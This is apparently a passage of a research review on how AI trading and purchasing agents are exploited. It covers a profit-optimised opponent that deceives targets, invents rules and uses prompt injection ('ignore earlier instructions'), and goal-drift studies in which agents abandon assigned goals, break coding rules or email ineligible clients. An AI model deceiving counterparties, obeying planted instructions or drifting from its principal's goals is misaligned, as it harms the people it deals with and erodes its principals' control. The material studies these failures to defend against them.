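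When the models used the random-number tool, their average error across nine prescribed probabilities fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. In the game, however, each model decided whether to ask for a number. Haiku did so almost every time. Gemma asked in 98% of decisions when Row's largest prize was twice the basic one, but in only 7% when it was more than twice as large, and in those versions it continued to choose Top nearly every time. The opponent's gain against Gemma halved, probably because Gemma randomised in the one version where both of its actions looked equally attractive.

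Foster suggests that a principal who knows the right probabilities should state them as well as supply the tool. The hotel's manager could do this easily for inspections. In a negotiation, the right probabilities depend on what the other side has to gain, which the manager may not know.

### Predictability and circular preferences

A consistent agent could make the same choices as Row and lose the same amount. If it expects Column to choose Left and Right equally often, it values Top at $45 and Bottom at $15 in the game above, so it picks Top. Foster read six of Qwen's replies as Row, and five gave this reason. The belief is wrong and an opponent profits from it, but the agent's preferences and probabilities are consistent, so by the test in the first section, inconsistency causes none of this loss.

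Some of the models' other choices do conflict. When Gemma had to answer immediately, with prizes of $400, $200 and $100, it always chose Top if the prompt listed Top first and never if the prompt listed it second. Without reasoning, Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. An agent that preferred one of the two actions would have no good reason to change its choice when the label changed. But an agent that chose Top whatever its label or position would be just as predictable, so making the choices consistent would not remove the opponent's profit.

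Gemini's reasoning as Row conflicted with its reasoning as Column. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would choose Top for the large prize, so it chose Right. If Gemini applied its Column reasoning when it played Row, it would predict Right and choose Bottom. But its move would still be predictable, and an opponent who expected Bottom could play Left and collect the same $20 it had earned against Top.

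The same remedies also affect the two weaknesses differently. Randomness helps a wholesaler who can repeat an offer until some instance of the agent accepts it (see the section on Goldstein's argument). The hotel's agent should therefore randomise the day it orders or the delivery it inspects, but not which of two contracts it prefers.

Reasoning also has mixed effects. Andrews cites a 2026 experiment by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the four requirements of expected utility theory, but considerably fewer when models reasoned at greater length. The preference-reversal experiment in the previous section also found fewer conflicts with more reasoning. In Foster's test with prescribed probabilities, however, reasoning made some models easier to predict. With reasoning, Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points because it always chose the more likely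 letter when the probabilities were unequal.

Foster did not test whether an opponent could discover these habits during play. If the habits persist across settings, a counterparty can use what it learns from one agent against other customers' agents built on the same model, so this knowledge becomes more valuable as more customers use the model.

### An opponent rewarded only for profit

An opponent in the matching-pennies game can only choose between two actions, but a supplier can also write whatever it likes. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) gave an opponent that freedom and searched for the instructions that made it the most money. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

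The opponent was always GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and the search changed its instructions while leaving the model itself alone. The search worked in rounds:

1. A program wrote three variants of each set of instructions it had kept so far.
2. The opponent used each variant in several games against the target agent, and the program averaged its profit.
3. The program kept the four most profitable variants and started again.

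After five rounds and at most about 60 variants, the program returned the best one. Its only feedback was the profit. Nobody told the opponent which tactics to use or judged whether its messages were honest.

The opponent played four games with each of six target models. In each game the two players could exchange messages and had at most ten turns between them.

- **Bargaining over a fixed sum.** The players divide 100 units, and each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 units of profit to share. Without a deal, both get zero.
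- **Auction.** Each player values an item at 30 and submits one secret bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
- **Buying and selling.** The opponent wants to rent a computer chip for a day, which is worth 80 to it. Providing the chip costs the target 40.
- **Shared project.** A project is worth 70 to each player and goes ahead if their secret contributions add up to at least 100. If they fall short, both players get their money back.

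Wang and colleagues compared the opponent's average profit over 20 games before the search with its average over 20 games afterwards. The ranges below cover the six targets.

| Game | Profit before the search | Profit after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a fixed sum | 20.25 to 22.00 | 39.10 to 65.00 |
| Auction | 4.45 to 14.49 | 16.80 to 29.15 |
| Buying and selling | 17.85 to 29.10 | 36.75 to 60.26 |
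| Shared project | 14.50 to 21.00 | 30.00 to 70.00 |

The opponent's profit rose against every target in every game after the search. The original opponent took about half of the available profit in the bargaining game, so testing with it alone would have suggested that the targets could resist exploitation.

Many of the later deals were worse for the target than no deal. In the bargaining game, the players' profits add up to 40 whenever they agree, so an opponent that makes more than 40 leaves the target with a loss. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent made a profit of 65 in every game. The target received 5 units and had costs of 30, a loss of 25 that it could have avoided by rejecting the deal.

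GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.10 units per game, although the opponent's average gain of only 39.10 makes it look like a safer target. Together the two averages add up to 26. Every deal creates 40 units of profit and every failure creates none, so 13 of the 20 games must have ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 refused seven times and lost about 20 units each time it agreed.

In the other games, GPT-OSS-120B rented out the chip for about 20 on average, half of what it cost to provide. It also paid for the whole shared project every time, spending at least 100 on something worth 70 to it. In the auction, its opponent won the item for less than 1 on average.

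### What caused these losses

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponent's messages by similarity and used a language model to name the groups. Some tactics were ordinary bargaining, such as opening with a very low offer, asking for the other side's lowest price, or making small concessions in return for larger ones. Others relied on false statements. The opponent posed as an official of the game, invented rules and penalties, or claimed that the numbers on the screen meant the opposite of what they appeared to mean. In some messages it used prompt injection, telling the target to ignore its earlier instructions.

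Wang and colleagues stress that many of the opponent's messages would look harmless to a typical security test, and that it did not rely mainly on the kinds of messages such tests look for. They classify behaviour by its outcome, so an honest low offer and an invented penalty both count as successful attacks if they make money. Finding the cause of a loss requires separating the two. By their descriptions, at least 12 of the 21 groups involve false promises, false authority, other deceit or planted instructions. They do not report how much money each group earned, so readers cannot tell how much of the losses came from deception, weak bargaining or inconsistency.

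A consistent agent would accept 5 units if it believed the screen showed the two shares in reverse, because it would think it was getting 95. Deception therefore explains that loss. An agent that rents out the chip for 43 when the buyer would have paid 80 has only bargained poorly, since it still makes a profit of 3. If every game ended in a deal, the opponent's average profit of 36.75 against GPT-5.2 in this game would correspond to an average price of about 43.

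In the harder cases, the target understands the terms and accepts a loss anyway. It is instructed to maximise its own payoff and would get zero by refusing, so accepting the deal conflicts with its goal. Under the first section's test, this is evidence of inconsistency if the agent also refuses the same deal in the same circumstances. The experiment could have checked for this by repeating a bad offer without the surrounding message, but it did not.

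A low opening offer could also succeed because the target is inconsistent. Suppose the target accepts 45 for the chip after an opening offer of 12, but holds out for 60 after an opening offer of 40. These choices conflict if the opening offer contained no information about what the buyer could pay. In practice, opening offers often contain such information, and a consistent seller may reasonably respond to it.

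None of the games allows a money pump like the one in the linen example, because each ends after a single deal. A conflict between the target's choices could at most make that deal worse for the target.

The result for GPT-OSS-120B is another reason to doubt that incoherent probabilities explain much of the damage. It was the most coherent of the 15 models whose forecasts Andrews and Sarkar tested, but in this experiment the opponent earned more from it than from any other target in all four games. The comparison is rough, because a model with coherent forecasts of stock returns may still make inconsistent choices in a negotiation. But it shows that a model can do very well on a test of coherence and still lose heavily to an opponent that is free to lie.

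The researchers could separate the causes by repeating the search with an opponent that can send only numerical offers. Any remaining loss could not come from false statements or planted instructions. They could then present the same offers in different orders to see whether the target's choices reversed.

### Teaching the target from its losses

Wang and colleagues also tried to protect the targets. They collected a target's worst games, such as those where it accepted a loss when it could have broken even. The target model read these games and wrote a short list of rules for avoiding the same mistakes. The researchers put the list at the start of the target's instructions and left the model itself unchanged.

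The new instructions helped every target in the bargaining game:

| Target | Average profit before | Average profit with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

Average profits also became positive in the chip rental and the shared project. In the auction, the opponent no longer won the item for 5 or less.

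The targets still bargained poorly. An even split would have given each 20 units, but the best averaged 9.30. An agent can reach a positive average by refusing the worst deals and accepting mediocre ones, so the rules may have stopped the most damaging tricks without improving the targets' bargaining much.

The reported scores also come from games against the same opponent that caused the losses. A real counterparty would change its approach once the old one stopped working. Wang and colleagues say, without giving figures, that preliminary tests against newly optimised opponents went well in most settings, but that a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair.

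The list of rules also gives little evidence of the original cause. A rule to ignore claims of authority would help against deception, and a rule never to accept less than one's costs would prevent a loss whatever its cause. In the bargaining game, a scaffold that rejected every share below 30 would have prevented all the negative results, including any caused by inconsistency. Such a limit would not stop a wholesaler from running the linen circle, in which each fee is small and each contract is acceptable by itself.

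### The order of offers in simulated shops

A seller may be able to profit from an agent's habits without conversation. In Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market described in the first section, sellers gained far more by answering quickly than by offering better quality. The size of that advantage alone does not show how often the order of offers reversed an agent's choice and how often the agent took an acceptable offer to save time.

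A practitioner's test in November 2026 varied where a fake deal appeared in the list of offers at fictional shops. Agents bought the deal 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time when it came elsewhere. Deception alone cannot explain this difference of 31 percentage points, because the deal was equally fake in every position. If the agents read the whole list before choosing, the difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the order mattered.

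The other 34% would remain even if the agents ignored the order. A shopping agent that consistently preferred the lowest price would buy the fake deal whenever it believed the offer, so making an agent more consistent could increase its losses to this kind of fraud. The figures come from a single test by one person, and agents may behave differently in real shops.

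## How goals and plans shift during long tasks

In the negotiation games that rewarded the opponent only for profit, the two players took at most ten turns in total. A purchasing agent may work on one task for weeks, and over that time it may gradually depart from the goal its principal assigned. Researchers call this goal drift.

Suppose the hotel's manager tells the agent to buy the cheapest linen that meets the hotel's standards. Suppliers and guests then send emails favouring organic cotton, and the agent starts buying it, although the manager hasn't changed the goal. A temporary sub-goal can also outlast its purpose. For example, the manager tells the agent to buy from one wholesaler until the hotel has spent $5,000 and earned a loyalty discount, and then to buy from whoever is cheapest. The agent keeps ordering from the same wholesaler after the hotel has spent $5,000. It may do so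 simply because its context is full of its own earlier orders, and a language model tends to continue the pattern of the text it reads.

Each of these orders can look reasonable by itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives this as the reason that goal drift is harder to detect and correct during a task than plain errors or repeated actions.

### Profit against emissions

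Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, were the first to systematically measure goal drift over long tasks. They tested four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, one quarter at a time, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It could not do both. In one sample quarter, for example, analysts forecast 11% growth for a high-emission stock and 1.67% for a low-emission one.

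For 30 quarters, the agents received news articles and emails that favored the other goal but never directly told them to change goals. In one example, a pension fund complained that the environmental policy was costing its members money. When an agent gave in to this pressure, it received articles praising the change.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

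$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad \phi = \frac{\text{money put into stocks that fit the goal}}{\text{money available to invest}}$$

Here φ_b is the share in the baseline run and φ_e is the share in the run with pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions just said to maximise profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, meaning they put less than about a tenth of their money into high-growth stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to minimise emissions, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

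The high scores probably overstate the effect of pressure. All the baseline runs used the stronger prompt, so the scores for the plain prompt reflect both the messages and the weaker instruction. Some of the emails also came from the fund's own investors and employees, and an agent told only to maximise profit might reasonably take their wishes into account.

### After the sub-goal

In a second set of tests, Arike and colleagues gave the agents a temporary sub-goal of maximising profit until the fund reached $5 billion. After that, the agents had to minimise emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. They had to check the fund's size themselves to know when to switch. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters, and the researchers then observed each agent for ten more. Each agent began those ten quarters with over 95% of its portfolio in high-growth stocks. All of these tests used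 strongly worded instructions, and half of them added messages favouring profit.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. In 240 runs, it always put at least as large a share of its new money into low-emission stocks as in its baseline runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell its old stocks in the hardest tests. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks without pressure, but it kept more of its old ones the longer the profit phase had lasted. Across the models, failing to sell old stocks was a larger problem than buying the wrong ones.

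When the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, the agents' answers generally matched their behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always gave the assigned goal, while GPT-4o mini, under pressure, gave a different goal in a large majority of runs.

Arike and colleagues then tested two explanations for why a longer sub-goal phase caused more drift. To test whether the instructions were too far back in the context, they replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. To test whether the larger portfolio was harder to manage, they cleared the agent's context but kept the portfolio, and drift no longer grew with the length of the phase.

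To test whether agents were imitating their own past actions, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings. An agent that copied them would produce nonsense and fail to trade. The agents did worse as the number of nonsense replies increased, and the models that had drifted most in the original tests were generally the most affected. This supports imitation as a cause of drift, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

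They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to drift in its purchases when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, but a later experiment examined the effect in more detail.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their score measures the agent's current position, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

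$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{money in right stocks} - \text{money in wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}$$

If the agent has invested all its money, the score is the share held in the wrong stocks. An agent with a quarter of its money in the wrong stocks scores 0.25.

The instructions strongly emphasised profit, while messages argued for lower emissions. Over 30 quarters, every model except the old GPT-4o mini stayed at zero, apart from minor fluctuations.

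The researchers then asked the newer models to continue, for ten quarters, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. The instructions still set profit as the goal, but the context now contained 30 quarters of GPT-4o mini's drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. When set to reason first, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it.

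In a related test, the inherited history began with 16 or 32 quarters devoted to lowering emissions, after which the agent should have switched to pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini played those quarters and ten more before handing over. Another test gave each model its own history of pursuing profit and then changed the original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. The table shows which models consistently reached the right goal.

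| Model | After drift under pressure | After 16-quarter sub-goal | After 32-quarter sub-goal | After its own goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
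| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

A "no" often means that the model only partly changed course. After the 32-quarter sub-goal, most models put new money into high-growth stocks but kept the low-emission ones they already held. In a run without an inherited history, Qwen wrote that profit was now its only objective and named two poor performers it could sell, but kept them because it hadn't been explicitly told to sell.

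The results depend on a few histories from one weak model, and individual models varied a good deal between runs. The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room and had to put insured patients first, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models returned to the assigned goal there after being given a history in which the agent had drifted from it, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. This example also shows why an agent should not always hold on to its principal's goal.

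Obedience to system instructions did not predict resistance to drift very well. When a user message directly contradicted the system instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system instructions in every run. Qwen followed them the next most often, although it had drifted in several other tests.

### Pressure in ordinary work

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by giving each one 12 tasks and a rule that put one value above another, such as speed above security. The code contained comments against the rule, some written as friendly tips from a colleague and others as notices from lawyers or auditors.

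GPT-5 mini started by following a rule that favoured speed over security. By the ninth task, when comments argued for security, it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It broke the rule far less often without the comments. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it rarely broke the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke rules mainly under pressure to favour privacy or security. In one test, however, Grok Code Fast 1 exported personal data without anonymising it because comments argued that the full data was more useful.

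GPT-5 mini resisted direct pressure in the trading simulation but failed in the coding tasks. This suggests that resistance in one setting is poor evidence of resistance in another, especially when the pressure appeals to something the model already favours.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) examined a simpler cause, a goal that nobody had written down properly. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong investment firm had to email clients, and only 14 of the 415 contacts met all the legal and company requirements. Over a simulated day, a manager sent six messages asking it to reach more people. When its instructions included the requirements, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs according to the results table, or 2 according to the abstract. When its instructions only described the job vaguely, it did so in 13 of 15 runs and reached up to 220 people.

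The vague version is weak evidence of drift, because the agent could not abandon requirements it never received. The messages also came from the principal's own manager. But even with clear instructions, the agent searched beyond the eligible contacts in all 15 runs. A test that counted only the emails it sent would have missed most of these early departures.

Voroshilov concludes that the agent dropped whichever requirement gave it the most extra contacts, regardless of legal importance. But in one of his results, the agent kept the consent requirement even though dropping it would have given 140 recipients and dropping the investor classification gave 94. It dropped consent when relaxing the classification would have given only 19. An agent that wanted a reasonable number of recipients at the lowest legal risk could consistently make both choices.

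### When changing course is right

An agent should sometimes abandon a plan. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan as a stack of goals, from the broadest to the most specific. The hotel agent's goals might be to save money, earn the loyalty discount, and place today's order with the wholesaler. "Stepping back" means dropping one or more of the lower goals and planning again from a higher one.

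The proposed rule is that the agent should step back if rebuilding its plan from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If another supplier cuts its price below the wholesaler's discounted price, the agent should reconsider today's order. This isn't dynamic inconsistency, because the agent is responding to new information. An agent that keeps ordering from the wholesaler after earning the discount makes the opposite mistake of failing to step back when it should.

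To see whether models followed the rule, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, a method that did not work on the equations they chose. The models had to notice this and switch to the quadratic formula. At intervals, the researchers interrupted and asked whether it was time to switch. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no such pattern. The answers varied considerably with the wording of the question, so this is only rough evidence that the stronger model was better at reconsidering its approach.

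Lucassen and colleagues also looked for circular preferences among cards in the strategy game Dominion. GPT-4 had fewer circular preferences than GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers showed each model one of its own, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes didn't. The test ended with that choice, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have chosen consistently afterwards.

Lucassen and colleagues saw this as only partly good news, because an agent that readily re-examines its plans may also re-examine its top-level goals and drop one its developers wanted it to keep.

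### Errors that vary from run to run

Goal drift pushes an agent in a particular direction. Long tasks can also make its mistakes more erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model many times on the same task and dividing its error into parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose the right price for some linen is $100. An agent that always offers $110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. An agent that offers $90 half the time and $110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because its average offer is correct. The researchers call the share of squared error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This is different from the incoherence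 in probabilities that makes a Dutch book possible.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Hard questions usually take longer, so the tests also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors seemed less consistent, though the data were noisy.

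A purchasing agent can reduce the variance by averaging several answers before it names a price, but it can't do the same with orders because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, actions in the world are often irreversible.

The drift experiments are compatible with the finding that errors become more erratic in long tasks, because the messages and histories in those experiments all pushed the agent in the same direction. In a long task without such a push, the wholesaler may know that the agent is likely to make a mistake but not which mistake it will make.

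### What a counterparty could gain

None of these studies includes anyone who profits from an agent's drift or instability. The Arike, Menon, Saebo and Voroshilov studies used pressure written in advance, and the Lucassen and Hägele studies measured instability without a trading partner. In the trading simulation, an agent that drifts away from profit gives up most of the forecast growth, but nobody collects it. Whether a counterparty could collect such a loss can so far only be inferred.

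One way a wholesaler could exploit this is to wait before raising its price. Suppose the hotel's agent has earned its loyalty discount and should now buy wherever linen is cheapest. The wholesaler raises its price to $55 a set while other suppliers charge $50, and the agent orders another 100 sets from the wholesaler out of habit. The hotel pays $500 more than it needed to. If a new instance of the agent with the same instructions, prices and spending total would have bought elsewhere, the loss comes from inconsistency.

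The wholesaler would need to know that the agent had drifted. To find out, it could try a small price increase or ask the agent what it was looking for, since the agents in Arike and colleagues' tests usually described their goals accurately. A supplier that already has the contract might profit without persuading the agent to buy anything new, because the agent might never cancel. Keeping old investments was the most persistent failure in both trading experiments.

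A money pump requires the agent to change back after its goal drifts, and a restart could cause this. The agent would begin the new session with its original goal and might then drift again, so a supplier could charge for each change, as with the switches between express and economy delivery in the first section. The timing would depend on a history that the supplier could see only in part, whereas in the rebate example the agent's preference reversed on a known date.

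The supplier could also apply the pressure. Arike and colleagues found that messages appealing to the agent's wish to be helpful worked better than blunt demands for a change. A wholesaler might truthfully write that its weavers will lose work if the hotel buys elsewhere. The loss is due to inconsistency if the agent would pay extra only after a long history of similar messages. If a new instance would also pay extra on reading this one, the agent instead has a steady preference that the manager doesn't share.

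The coding experiment shows how easily such pressure can become deception or prompt injection. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent security concerns, which would be deception. The strongest comments in the experiment also gave orders "effective immediately", and an outsider who planted such a comment would be using prompt injection.

A counterparty normally can't write an agent's past replies, as the researchers did, but it can influence them through its requests. If drift comes mainly from the agent imitating its past replies, sending it long irrelevant documents would achieve little, but getting it to approve 30 small surcharges might make it more likely to approve a large one. Researchers could test this by offering the same large surcharge to two instances with identical instructions and prices, only one of which had already approved the small surcharges. They could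 also let a profit-seeking opponent choose the requests.

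## How inconsistency arises between instances and components

Goal drift makes an agent inconsistent because its behaviour changes over time. A system of several instances can be inconsistent even if each instance's preferences stay fixed and each would be safe from a money pump on its own.

### A vote among consistent instances

Suppose the hotel's scaffold sends every offer to three instances of one model, each with a different role. The finance instance ranks the linen contracts A, B, C from best to worst, the logistics instance ranks them B, C, A, and the housekeeping instance ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive. The hotel holds contract A, and the system pays $1 for a swap whenever at least two instances vote for it.

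| Swap offered | Finance | Logistics | Housekeeping | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | Against | For | For | 2 to 1 |
| C for B | For | For | Against | 2 to 1 |
| B for A | For | Against | For | 2 to 1 |

The hotel ends up with contract A again and $3 less. Price, delivery time and cloth produced the same three rankings in the first section, but here each ranking belongs to a separate instance. All three instances would reject the swaps as a package, because each would rather keep A than pay $3 to get it back. The wholesaler wins the votes by offering the swaps one at a time.

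*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this problem to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox. Harris notes that it is also why a company board that decides by majority vote can be exploitable even when none of its members is.

A majority vote among three instances can produce a circle only if each instance ranks a different contract last. If no instance ranked A last, the two that prefer C to A would both have to rank B last. A majority would then prefer C to B, which would break the circle. The same reasoning applies to B and C. If the three instances ranked the three contracts at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a circle.

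Role prompts could raise that figure, because they are meant to make instances weigh things differently. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that agents representing different groups in healthcare may give up their differing priorities when they discuss a decision. Those differences were the reason for having several agents, so losing them would remove the benefit of the roles along with the circle. So far, only the argument above supports the idea that role prompts lead a system to accept a circle of paid trades.

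*Beyond Arrow* (2026) gives better evidence that majorities form circles in real data. It ranked language models on six measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output, in each of the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU. In 51 subjects, there were three measures and three models for which majority vote among the measures ranked the models in a circle. A subject counted if it had even one circle, so the result is little guide to how common circles are, though a wholesaler looking for a circle also needs only one.

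Requiring a unanimous vote would stop the linen circle, because no swap has the support of all three instances. The system would then have gaps in its preferences, like the agent that could not rank cotton against bamboo. It would keep whatever it held and reject many offers that two of its three instances preferred.

### Several rankings inside one model

A model may behave like a group of voters even when the scaffold uses only one role. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to choose between two items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope lasts longer. They repeated every comparison with different wordings and in both orders.

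Their test of transitivity is stricter than the majority test that Song and colleagues used on gambles. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule more often than a single ranking with random errors could explain. Many of these failures would not allow a money pump, since a model that picks A over C 65% of the time fails the test without having circular preferences. But some failures did involve circular preferences. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

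Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of several consistent rankings:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here π_k is how often ranking k is used, θ_ik is item i's score in that ranking, and α_k is the share of the ranking's choices that are random, with both options equally likely. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. GPT-OSS 20B's moral choices fitted about four rankings. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices fitted one, although its choices between jokes fitted about three.

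These results match Goldstein's description of a model that gives some weight to each of several competing views. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the model behaves as if the rankings existed inside it, and the results don't show that they do.

The difference matters to a wholesaler who can start new sessions. Suppose each session keeps to one of the three linen rankings, chosen with equal probability. Each session refuses one of the swaps, so none will complete the circle alone. But two sessions in three accept any given swap, so a wholesaler who offers each swap to new sessions until one accepts needs an average of 1.5 attempts per swap, or 4.5 for the whole circle. It is unknown whether real sessions keep to one ranking, because the experiment collected separate choices.

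### Circles in model judgments

Many scaffolds use a model as a judge to choose between two texts, such as two draft replies or two suppliers' proposals. If the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, any system that follows its choices will be inconsistent in the same way.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models as judges of other models' answers. For each instruction, the judge compared three answers in pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments broke transitivity for about 4% of instructions when the answers came from models of clearly different quality, and for about 8% when the models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments did so for 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the quality gap. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested newer models as judges of long answers, found circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for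 GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

These rates are higher than most in the tests with gambles and investments. One likely reason is that a long text has many qualities to compare, and a judge may weight them differently from one pair to the next. The circles occur mainly among texts of nearly equal quality, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. This limits the profit on each swap, since an agent will not pay much for a contract that is barely better than the one it has. But the wholesaler writes the contracts, so it can make three of them nearly equal.

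When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, the circles among the 20 models disappeared. Averaging helped here but voting hurt in the linen example because the disagreements have different sources. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) distinguishes circles caused by random errors from circles caused by weighing several qualities. Repeated judgments cancel random errors, but repeating the vote would not settle the linen case, because the three instances would vote the same way every time.

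### Two prices for one item

Separate instances can also lose money without voting on anything. Suppose one instance buys bathrobes for the hotel and another sells them in its gift shop. The purchasing instance expects a wedding party, values a robe at $13 and will pay $12. The shop instance wants to clear its shelves, values a robe at $9 and will sell for $10. A customer buys a robe in the shop for $10 and sells it, unworn, to the purchasing instance for $12, so the hotel loses $2.

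| | Purchasing instance | Shop instance | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robes | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cash | −$12 | +$10 | −$2 |
| Gain by the instance's own valuation | +$1 | +$1 | |

After 50 rounds the hotel has lost $100 without the customer telling a lie, although each instance could report a gain of $50. Buying at $12 makes sense only if a robe is worth at least $12 to the hotel, and selling at $10 makes sense only if it is worth at most $10, so no single valuation justifies both trades. The wedding party doesn't justify them either, since a consistent agent that knew about it would stop selling robes at $10. A unanimous vote would not help, because neither instance sees the other's trades.

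The scheme requires a system that both buys and sells the same item and accepts goods from its own customers. Few hotels would set up such a system deliberately, but a company that trades currencies, tickets or used equipment might.

### Sessions that share no memory

The two robe prices can coexist because a model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the scaffold stores it. Separate sessions also accounted for most of the conflict that Andrews and Sarkar found among GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities.

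*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, as tool-using agents, running each ten times on 19 office tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order in which agents used tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. The details they entered, such as dates and search terms, had an average overlap of only 0.69, and 0.52 when the request was vague.

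Yagubyan calls the differences in detail benign because they did not predict whether the agent completed the task. Many were different ways of writing the same name or date. In a negotiation, however, the price is one of the details. Two instances that follow the same steps but enter different prices, such as $10 and $12, would look very similar on the first measure, yet a customer could exploit the difference.

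Making the model choose its most likely word every time does not guarantee identical behaviour. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, point out that small differences in a tool's reply, or even in how the hardware rounds numbers, can send two runs in different directions. They observed agents giving users contradictory information from the same starting point. To measure how far two runs separate, they add up the disagreements:

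$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right]$$

The two runs take actions a_t and a′_t at step t. The disagreement d is 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9, two runs that contradict each other on their first three steps and agree afterwards score 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

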